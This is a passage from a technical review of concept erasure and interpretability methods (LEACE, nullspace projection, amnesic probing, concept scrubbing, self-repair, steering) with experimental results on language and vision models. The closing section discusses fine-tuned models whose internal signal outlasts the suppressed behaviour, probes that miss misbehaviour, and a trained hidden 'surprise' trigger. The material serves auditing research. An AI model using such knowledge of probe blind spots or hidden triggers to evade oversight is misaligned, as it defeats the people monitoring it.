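He et al. found the expected trace in CelebA. For CLIP, a linear attacker who knew the task label had a conditional AUROC of 0.579 on average and 0.619 in the most strongly associated third of pairs. But most CelebA pairs are only weakly associated, so this mechanism explains little of the much higher nonlinear scores.

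More elaborate erasers with the same aim have the same problem. SPLINCE, for example, equalises the concept means but preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label, so by design it keeps the last term away from zero. Erasing all statistical dependence on the concept does not help either, for the reason *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* gave about overall and within-occupation distributions.

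### Erasing within task groups

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, which removes the two within-group covariances, *c*₀ and *c*₁, and leaves the part of the concept signal that comes from the task label. It uses the same least-squares formula as LEACE but deletes up to two directions. In the example, the concept lies along the second activation in both groups, so the new eraser deletes that activation and keeps the first. The diagnosis remains as clear as before, and patients with the same diagnosis have identical vectors.

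Fitting this eraser requires examples labelled for both the task and the concept. Once the eraser is fitted, the owner applies one formula to every vector without needing to know the patient's diagnosis. A probe that ignores diagnosis will still detect the tube, because patients with a tube now average 8 on the remaining activation and the others average 2.

#### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

The medical test used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, on which experts had marked collapsed lungs and chest tubes. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The main encoder was RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on other chest X-rays.

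| AUROC on new patients | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vectors alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

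After LEACE, the vectors passed two standard audits. A linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, as it had to. The other audit compares the attacker with someone who knows only the diagnosis, whose AUROC for the tube is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\Pr(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - \Pr(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)\big|$$

or 0.886 here. The attacker scored 0.804 from the vectors alone, so by this standard the vectors revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis.

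But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker's AUROC was 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797). He and colleagues had set a noise threshold of 0.578 by shuffling the tube labels. The second audit did not detect the leak because its score also includes pairs of patients with different diagnoses. LEACE had made those pairs harder to rank, which lowered the overall score below 0.886.

Some of the leakage came from sampling error in the eraser, so He and colleagues also fitted LEACE on the vectors they released. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still reached 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. Task-conditional LEACE reduced these to 0.502 and 0.483, which supports the covariance argument.

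The evidence comes from one pair of labels. Each test set had only 34 X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung, and He and colleagues had explored these data before fixing their hypotheses. However, the nonlinear attacker got similar results after LEACE on two other encoders, with conditional AUROCs of 0.723 and 0.731.

Orthogonalisation, another published method, made the leak worse. It subtracts the average effect of the tube from the vector of every patient who has one. In the two-activation example, it would subtract 6 from both activations of those patients, so the activation that had held only the diagnosis would then also encode tube status. On the real X-rays, it raised the nonlinear attacker's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944.

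#### Who pays for the erasure

LEACE reduced the linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs by 0.176, but the nonlinear classifier's by only 0.021. After LEACE, linear classifiers could no longer use some of the information about the diagnosis, along with the information about the tube, but a nonlinear classifier could recover much of both.

In the small example, a patient with a collapsed lung and a tube is 10 above a healthy patient without a tube before erasure, and only 4 above afterwards. Treated collapsed lungs (those with a tube) also became harder to detect on the X-rays. Before erasure, the linear classifier separated them from X-rays with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.886 for untreated ones. After erasure with LEACE, the AUROC was 0.614 for treated cases and 0.808 for untreated ones.

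He and colleagues derived a formula for this cost. Suppose a linear score for the task is normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups, and separates the task classes by Δ standard deviations whether or not the concept is present. Let β be the difference between probabilities in the audit formula above, without the absolute value, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. If β is positive, the AUROC for comparing task positives that have the concept with task negatives that lack it changes as follows:

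$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

With β = 0.6, an AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.70. The AUROC for comparisons between positives without the concept and negatives with it rises to 0.98, but these comparisons are less common. On CelebA, predictions from the unedited vectors explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in this part of the loss. An owner could therefore estimate how much performance users of linear models would lose before erasing anything.

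Task-conditional LEACE reduced the linear loss on the X-rays from 0.176 to 0.042, while conditional leakage stayed about the same. However, its overall score for the tube was 0.857, compared with 0.804, so an auditor who looked only at that score would rate it the worse eraser.

Task-conditional LEACE did not stop nonlinear attackers, who still reached 0.767 within diagnosis groups. It also has to estimate a direction of 768 numbers in each task group, and the group without a collapsed lung had only about 100 X-rays with a tube. In that group, the linear attacker did better after task-conditional LEACE (0.651) than after ordinary LEACE (0.608). On CelebA, the benefit was concentrated in strongly associated pairs, and the average benefit was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

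*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* takes a different approach to the same problem, first transforming the vectors so that task and concept overlap less, then applying existing erasers. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of task label and concept rose by an average of 21.89 points, with similar leakage. The paper measures how recoverable a concept is mainly with linear and logistic probes, so the results provide little evidence about how well nonlinear attackers could recover it.

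### Erasers that target nonlinear probes

#### Kernelised erasure

One way to extend linear erasure is to compute nonlinear features of each vector, such as products of its activations, and erase the concept linearly from those. Kernel methods make this practical. A kernel measures the similarity between two vectors and equals the inner product of their features, so an algorithm can use very many features without listing them. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, trained a classifier to predict the concept from such features, and trained a projection to thwart the classifier by removing one direction from the feature space. They then trained a small network to turn each original vector into a new one whose features match the edited features.

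They tested the method on GloVe word vectors for words with a male or female bias. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel could identify the bias with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, a classifier with the same kernel and settings was only 49% to 75% accurate, depending on the kernel.

The protection did not transfer to other nonlinear classifiers. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using that kernel scored 59%, but one using a polynomial kernel with different settings scored 98%. A network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. Averaging all the kernels or learning a weighted mixture of them did not help.

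Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that kernelised erasure blocks linear classifiers in only one feature space, so an attacker can still apply a further nonlinear function to the edited features. Linear erasure has the same weakness in a smaller space.

Kernelised erasure did little damage, but it also left much of the concept in place. On biographies encoded by BERT, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 76.9% to 74.2%. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether male and female first names were still closer to stereotypically associated words, such as the names of scientific and artistic fields. The association score fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 for every kernel, including the linear one. An eraser's resistance to nonlinear probes therefore did not predict how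 much it reduced this bias.

#### Matching whole distributions

Later methods try to make the vectors with and without the concept follow the same distribution. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measure the difference between two distributions by comparing similarities within and between the groups:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x_1, x_1') + \mathbb{E}\,k(x_0, x_0') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x_1, x_0)$$

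Here *x*₁ and *x*₁′ are independent vectors from the group with the concept, and *x*₀ and *x*₀′ are from the group without it. The Gaussian kernel *k* is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. With this kernel, the measure is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The method, LEOPARD, searches for the projection that makes this difference smallest while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. The projection is linear, but the criterion for choosing it covers nonlinear differences. LEOPARD had difficulty removing strong linear signals, so its better version first applies a form of LEACE.

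A nonlinear probe identified gender from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors for biographies with 99.4% accuracy. Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.5%. After Saillenfest and Lemberger reduced the vectors to 150 dimensions, the probe scored 55.9%, and accuracy on professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Reducing them to 50 dimensions brought both accuracies to 54.1%. If a concept is spread across many dimensions, a method that can only delete dimensions also removes a lot of other information.

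The gender probe, a small network from the scikit-learn library, reached 54.1% accuracy but apparently missed some of the gender information left in the edited vectors. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a nonlinear profession classifier on these 50-dimensional vectors and compared how often it assigned each profession to men and to women. The absolute differences added up to 0.29 over the 28 professions, enough to guess gender from the predicted profession alone with about 57% accuracy in a balanced sample. The edited vectors were the classifier's only input, so they must have contained at least that much information about gender.

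#### Erasing in several rounds

Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' method, replaces the projection with a series of small networks. It penalises HSIC, the sum of the squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the edited vector and functions of the concept. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the concept are independent. Each round reduces this dependence a little, then rearranges the vectors so that the next round can more easily preserve information about the task.

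Akbari and colleagues tried several nonlinear attackers and reported results for the most accurate one. On three datasets, the best earlier method left the attacker's accuracy 8 to 12 points above chance when the language model was frozen, and 12 to 14 points above when they had fine-tuned it for the task. Obliviator brought accuracy close to chance in every case.

The loss of task accuracy depended on the language model. Using profession labels to guide the erasure, Obliviator removed gender from DeepSeek's vectors with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. The loss was larger with BERT's vectors. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss partly reflects how a particular model mixes information about gender and profession, not only how the two are related in the world. The loss also grew when they sampled the data so that the task and the concept were more strongly associated.

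Simai and colleagues compared Obliviator with their own method, which rebuilds each original vector from an edited code and the concept's true label. Their attacker was a network with five hidden layers. They trained it three times from different starting points and kept the highest accuracy. On the BERT biographies, where chance was 53.7%, the approximate results were:

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
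|---|---|---|
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
| Simai and colleagues, without profession labels | 56% | 74% |

These figures are favourable because each method's result comes from the best of five training runs. The attacker also scored further above chance on vectors from a LLaMA model, where it identified gender with about 63% accuracy when the method kept 81% accuracy on professions.

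Here too, embeddings that are independent of gender overall could still reveal it within a profession (conditional leakage), because men and women are unevenly distributed across professions. These evaluations did not train attackers within professions. He et al. did measure conditional leakage, but they note that they have no nonlinear eraser that targets it.

Simai and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data in which one of three content variables partly determined the concept. The method kept a nonlinear probe at chance however strong this overlap was. As the overlap grew, the overlapping variable became steadily harder to recover, while the other two were almost unaffected.

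#### Attackers who can undo the edit

An attacker who knows the formula used to erase an attribute may be able to reverse it. Simai and colleagues tested this on final-layer vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B, using toxic and non-toxic prompts. Newly trained probes detected toxicity in the unedited vectors with 86.8% accuracy, and the prompt's topic alone was enough for 71.4%. An earlier method, MiMiC, gives the vectors for toxic and non-toxic prompts the same mean and covariance. Probes trained on its output scored 71.3%, about the same as from topic alone. When Simai and colleagues first applied the inverse of MiMiC's formula to that output, the probes scored 84.9%.

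An invertible edit cannot destroy information, no matter how far the probe's score falls. The method from Simai and colleagues compresses the vector to 512 numbers and cannot be inverted, so the probe's score stayed at 77.1% even when the attacker knew the formula. When the attacker did not know the formula, this method appeared to erase less than the invertible edit.

At every step while the model wrote, Simai and colleagues replaced the final-layer vector with a version that had been compressed and rebuilt with the concept removed. The text became unusable, and its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the original model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Compressing and rebuilding the vectors without changing the concept did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error rather than the loss of the concept.

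## Interventions on redundant and distributed encodings

Researchers can also use an eraser to test whether a running network uses a concept. They delete the concept in one place, let the later layers run on the edited activations, and check whether the behaviour changes. If it does not, the network may not have been using the concept there, or it may have used another copy instead. Which explanation is right depends partly on how the network stored the concept.

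### Distributed and redundant codes

A distributed encoding spreads one signal over many activations, each of which carries little information alone. Suppose a layer has 100 activations with independent noise, and the class means in each are 0.2 standard deviations apart. For a balanced concept, a probe on one activation is 54% accurate, and the best linear probe on all 100 is 84% accurate. A redundant encoding contains several copies of the signal, each sufficient by itself. In an extreme case, all 100 activations hold the same number, whose class means are two standard deviations apart. A probe on any one activation is then 84% accurate, the same as a probe on the whole layer.

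Ablating a component means replacing its output with zero or another uninformative value. Ablating one activation makes almost no difference to either layer, so it can't be used to distinguish the two codes. Ablating 99 activations can, because accuracy falls to 54% with the distributed code but stays at 84% with the redundant one.

A linear eraser works even when one vector contains several copies of a concept. The difference between the class means combines the signals from all the activations, so deleting that direction makes the means equal and leaves linear probes at chance in both layers. Copies in other layers or at other token positions are harder to remove, because editing one vector does not change them and the bypass paths described earlier can carry them to the output.

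### Iterative nullspace projection

Before LEACE, a popular way to erase a concept from finished vectors was iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). For a concept with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, and take its weight vector *w*.
2. Subtract from every vector the part that lies along *w*, so that the classifier's weighted sum becomes zero for every input:

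$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. Its weight vector lies at right angles to the earlier ones, because the vectors no longer vary in those directions.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common class.

(The nullspace of *w* is the set of vectors whose weighted sum is zero.) Each round removes one dimension for a two-valued concept and up to *k* dimensions for a concept with *k* values.

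Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, although a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions. The number of rounds is not a count of independent encodings, as a small example shows.

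#### Two noisy copies

Suppose a balanced concept appears twice in a vector. The class means are 2 apart in both activations, but the noise has a variance of 1 in *x*₁ and 4 in *x*₂. The best linear probe weights each copy by its gap divided by its noise variance, which gives 2 and 0.5, or a direction of (4, 1). Its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\tfrac{2^2}{1} + \tfrac{2^2}{4}}\right) = \Phi(1.12) \approx 87\%$$

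where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. What a fresh probe can do after one projection depends on which direction the projection deletes:

| Direction deleted | What remains | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both activations | 87% |
| The probe's weights, (4, 1) | *x*₁ − 4*x*₂ | 65% |
| The difference of class means, (1, 1) | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 50% |

The probe gives little weight to the noisy copy, so deleting the probe's direction leaves much of that copy behind. In the remaining combination, *x*₁ − 4*x*₂, the class means are 6 apart and the standard deviation is about 8.1, which still allows 65% accuracy. The difference of class means weights both copies equally, so deleting it leaves *x*₁ − *x*₂, in which the two signals cancel and only noise remains.

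Iterative projection would therefore need a second round and would delete the whole two-dimensional space, even though removing one direction would be enough. If the noise were equal in both activations, the probe would weight them equally and one round would remove both copies.

Two rounds of projection can also be necessary when there is only one copy of the concept. Let *x*₁ be the concept (+1 or −1) plus noise with a variance of 1, and let *x*₂ be the same noise alone. *x*₂ does not predict the concept by itself, but a probe can subtract it from *x*₁ to predict the concept perfectly. After projection removes that probe's direction, the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ still predicts the concept with 69% accuracy. The number of rounds also depends on how the noise is correlated across dimensions, so needing many rounds does not by itself prove that there are many independent encodings.

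Results on GloVe vectors support this. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment by deleting the difference of class means. Deleting this one direction hid gender from linear classifiers, whereas iterative projection needed 10 to 15 rounds. When they added neutral words as a third class and deleted two directions, linear accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 34.9% after iterative projection and about 33% for a blind guess. A nonlinear classifier still scored 81.6%.

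Iterative projection had some benefits over the single projection. Its vectors agreed better with people's ratings of word similarity (a correlation of 0.489 against 0.373) and showed weaker gender stereotypes on two of three tests. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements by following their single projection with random ones, so the extra rounds had changed the vectors in ways that weren't specific to gender.

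### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used iterative projection to find which properties BERT relies on to predict words. They erased a property from BERT's final vectors, passed the edited vectors to the word-prediction layer, and measured how often the predictions were still correct. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

Before any deletion, accuracy was 94%, since BERT could see the word it was predicting.

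| Property erased | Directions deleted, out of 768 | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy, random directions deleted | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
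| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Erasing information about grammatical relations reduced word accuracy to 7.1%, but this required deleting 738 of the 768 directions, and deleting 738 random directions reduced accuracy almost as much. The effect was clearer for the 12 part-of-speech tags, where the targeted deletion reduced accuracy by 28 points more than the random one. A probe could easily find phrase boundaries, but erasing them did not reduce word accuracy.

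Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from erasing the property (*p* = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, and the raw accuracies have very different baselines, from 11% for grammatical relations to 86% for named entities. Rescaling the accuracies against chance raises the rank correlation to about 0.6, but a correlation of that size could easily be accidental with only six points. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence because it shows directly that a property can be easy to decode from a layer when the prediction made from that layer does not depend on it.

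Erasing part of speech also affected BERT's predictions as one would expect if BERT had been using it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words BERT had to predict, the erasure lowered its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. The model more often put content words where grammar required function words, replacing "and" with "rotate" in one sentence. For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards.

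#### Recovery in later layers

Elazar and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers above it. When the input words were unmasked and the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, the later probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. As in BlueDot's puzzle network, a linear probe that fails at one layer can succeed at a later one.

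The later layers had at least two possible sources for the missing information. The edited vectors may have kept a nonlinear trace of it. Elazar and colleagues also left BERT's special marker tokens unedited, and attention could have copied information from them. When the words were hidden, the later layers recovered much less. After erasure at the second layer, probes on all layers above scored between 33% and 42%, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most common tag.

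The erasure method also affects where a concept appears to matter. *LEACE* repeated the experiment on BERT, erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. The LEACE formula removed 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. The peak at layer 6 may be due more to the removal of 343 extra dimensions than to the loss of part-of-speech information.

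### Concept scrubbing

Later layers may restore a concept after an edit at one layer, so the next step is to edit every layer. Iterative projection is too destructive for this, because deleting hundreds of dimensions at every layer makes a language model's output incoherent. Belrose and colleagues instead used LEACE, in a procedure they call concept scrubbing.

Concept scrubbing fits an eraser to each layer in order, because every edit changes the activations that later layers produce and erasers fitted to the unedited model would not account for those changes. It fits LEACE to the input of the first layer, applies the edit, runs that layer on the edited activations, fits the next eraser to the result, and continues through the last layer. This procedure removes copies of the concept at every token position and in every layer, provided the copies are linear.

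Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven models in two families, LLaMA and Pythia, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and another four million to test them. An automatic tagger supplied the labels. As a control, they deleted a random subspace with the same number of dimensions at each layer. They also tried SAL, an older eraser that does not adjust for correlations between activations. The losses below are in bits per byte of text, and lower is better:

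| Model | Unedited | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
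| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The last column is the loss of a predictor based only on how common each token is. Scrubbing with LEACE more than doubled every model's loss, while the random deletions barely changed it. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They attribute SAL's higher losses to collateral damage, and note that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the concept's importance.

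LEACE probably also overestimates how much the model relies on part of speech, at least in Pythia. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than the predictor that ignores context. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model worse than that, so some of the damage must come from running the layers on activations they were never trained to handle. The random control does not measure this damage well. It deletes as many dimensions as LEACE, but 17 random dimensions out of several thousand contain well under 1% of the variation on average, so it probably changes the activations much less than LEACE does.

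### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a whole component, such as an attention layer, the output often changes less than the component's own contribution would suggest. In this effect, called self-repair, later components behave differently when the ablated one is missing, partly making up for the loss.

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and each layer adds to or subtracts from that score. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how later layers' contributions to the top token's logit changed. They used 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

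When a layer in the middle of the network was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late feedforward layers, which normally lower the leading token's score and now lowered it less. On average, the repair was incomplete for ablations at every layer past the thirteenth. The model compensated even though it had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables units during training and that some researchers had suspected was why networks learn to compensate.

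Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text and measured how much the rest of the model compensated. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and larger than the head's contribution on another.

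Part of the contribution lost when an attention head is removed is restored by a side effect of normalization. Before producing a token, the model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division scales up everything else, including the evidence for the correct token from other components. By a rough estimate, this restored 30% of a head's contribution on average across many layers, without any change in the other components' outputs.

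#### Backups and counterweights

A name-prediction task shows how strong the compensation can be. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the margin between the two names' logits by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and these eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

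A backup like this can look irrelevant in the intact network. Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much more damage removing each head does once the three main heads are gone. Ranking heads by this increase identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method they tried that examines only the intact network. To check that this was not a reaction to damage in general, they selected, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 sets that best matched the three main heads in depth and size of effect. Removing these sets instead gave an AUROC of about 0.40.

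Self-repair does not always mean that the network has a second copy. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds *x* to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. If researchers remove the earlier component, the later one stops subtracting. The logit then falls by 0.3*x* instead of *x*, which looks like 70% repair even though no other component has taken over.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such counterweights explain self-repair in general. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of removing this signal, they varied its strength λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They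 then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct answer, and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A backup that switches on only when the signal disappears would give a flat line followed by a rise. Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of the 81 directions had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the direction counteracted the signal in proportion to its strength. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of the direction's range. On the names task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven counteracted the signal.

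This is good evidence that the compensation is often already in place before any ablation. But it covers only one true-or-false task and one set of heads, and Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the 81 directions for their connection to words about truth. The backups can still matter, because a head that counts against the correct name in the intact network can count towards it once the main heads are removed. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell sharply.

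#### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair on the names task across six Pythia models. In each model, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the name to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the ablation had removed. The largest, with 12 billion, still had a net loss of 0.38 logits.

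Much of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the name the model is about to predict. These heads subtracted 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so there was less suppression to release. Other attention heads also compensated less. The trend also appeared in OPT, a second family of models, but on the same task, so it may not extend to other tasks. Even so, one can't assume a large model will compensate for an ablation because a small one did.

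When behaviour survives an ablation, the network may have another copy of the concept. Later components that normally counteract the ablated one may also have stopped doing so, or the ablation may have rescaled the final vector. Removing the suspected copies together, or holding later components at their normal outputs, can help an auditor tell these causes apart.

### Directions that steer and directions the network needs

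Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of some direction to its activations. If the behaviour then appears, the direction is sufficient for it. They test whether the direction is necessary by deleting it and seeing whether the behaviour stops, but neither result implies the other.

Redundancy is one reason. If a network refuses a request whenever either of two token positions signals harm, adding the signal at one position causes a refusal, but deleting it there does not prevent one. Another reason is that strong steering can activate parts of a network that normally do nothing. Suppose the output is

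$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(c - 5)$$

and both *a* and *c* stay between 0 and 1 on real inputs. The second unit is then always off. Adding 10 to *c* produces a large output, although deleting *c* would never change the network's behaviour.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) tested features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into many separate features. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour the researchers knew was tied to it. According to the paper, this is because several features can encode the same concept and the model can derive the same information again from another token. The researchers chose steering because it works despite both problems, but steering cannot show how much the behaviour normally depends on the feature.

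*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested one fitted direction by adding it and by deleting it. Adding it was enough to make a model's answers go off course, which the paper calls derailing. Deleting it at every layer reduced derailed answers from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Deleting a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed answers, even though it changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 answers in each half. The fitted direction was therefore responsible for most of the derailing, but not all of it.

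The directions that steer a model best may not be the ones that represent the concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B with the features a sparse autoencoder had found for the same concepts. Vectors trained to change the model's output had the largest effects but were nearly at right angles to the concept's own features. The comparison assumes that the autoencoder found the right features, which is uncertain.

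Steering may also need unnaturally large signals because the network partly cancels them. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. The next layer may therefore remove a concept that a probe reads easily at the layer before it.

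### Damage beyond the concept

In all these experiments, the intervention may change more than the concept. It may also delete correlated features, as when a probe for an attribute learns features of the task, or it may produce activations that no real input would cause. The behaviour could then stop even if the network had not been using the concept.

Erasing a concept may unavoidably damage a model's other abilities. *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that harmful concepts can be erased without such damage in linear settings, but not in general. Elazar and colleagues checked how much damage erasure had done by attaching the erased property's true label to each edited vector and retraining the output layer. With the 12 part-of-speech tags restored, word accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, above its original level, so the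 erasure had not destroyed much else that the output layer needed. The labels and retraining add 3 to 4 points even when nothing is missing. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%.

A fitted direction should also work on held-out examples. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) deleted three directions out of 4,096 from a model's activations on medical questions. A probe's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 25.8%, but by only 0.2 points on held-out data. The three directions had captured chance patterns in the sample, and steering along them did not reliably change the model's behaviour either.

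#### Staying within the normal range

Setting an activation to zero may seem neutral, but it often isn't. Suppose a neuron has a value of 4 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, a value *v* corresponds to a strength of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where *m* is the midpoint, here 3, and Δ is the false value minus the true one, here −2. Zero corresponds to λ = −3. Ablating the neuron therefore doesn't remove the signal for "true". It replaces it with a signal for "false" three times as strong as the false statement's own. Using the neuron's average over many prompts is better, but the average may still be far from the midpoint of a particular pair.

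Ahmad and colleagues keep the neuron's values within the range that real statements produce by choosing λ themselves and fitting their lines only between −1 and 1. Below −1, the later directions stopped responding in proportion. Rushing and Nanda suggest replacing a head's output with its output on other text instead of zero, or holding the final scaling step fixed. Even then, a value that is natural on its own can form an unnatural combination with the values around it.

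Random controls should match the size of the edit as well as the number of dimensions. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) tested whether models that control a moving agent use a direction from which a probe could read the agent's rotation. The researchers compared edits along this direction with 20 random edits of the same size. As a positive control, they also steered along a direction for the target's position, to check that an edit at that token could change the agent's turn. Without such a check, an intervention with no effect could mean either that the network ignores the concept or that no edit at that token would have changed the behaviour.

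## Language models fine-tuned to suppress a behaviour or forget a topic

Fine-tuning can suppress a behaviour in a language model long before it removes the internal signal behind that behaviour, so a newly trained probe still detects the signal after the behaviour has stopped. A model can also misbehave while a probe for the misbehaviour scores at chance, in some cases because the probe had learned to recognise telltale words that the model no longer produces.

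### A trigger that outlasted its behaviour

In the experiment that taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct to say "surprise" on cue, the cue depended on a decision tree over several of the user's details, so no single word in the prompt identified it. The researcher chose this design because a linear probe was unlikely to predict the tree's result very accurately unless the model had already computed it.

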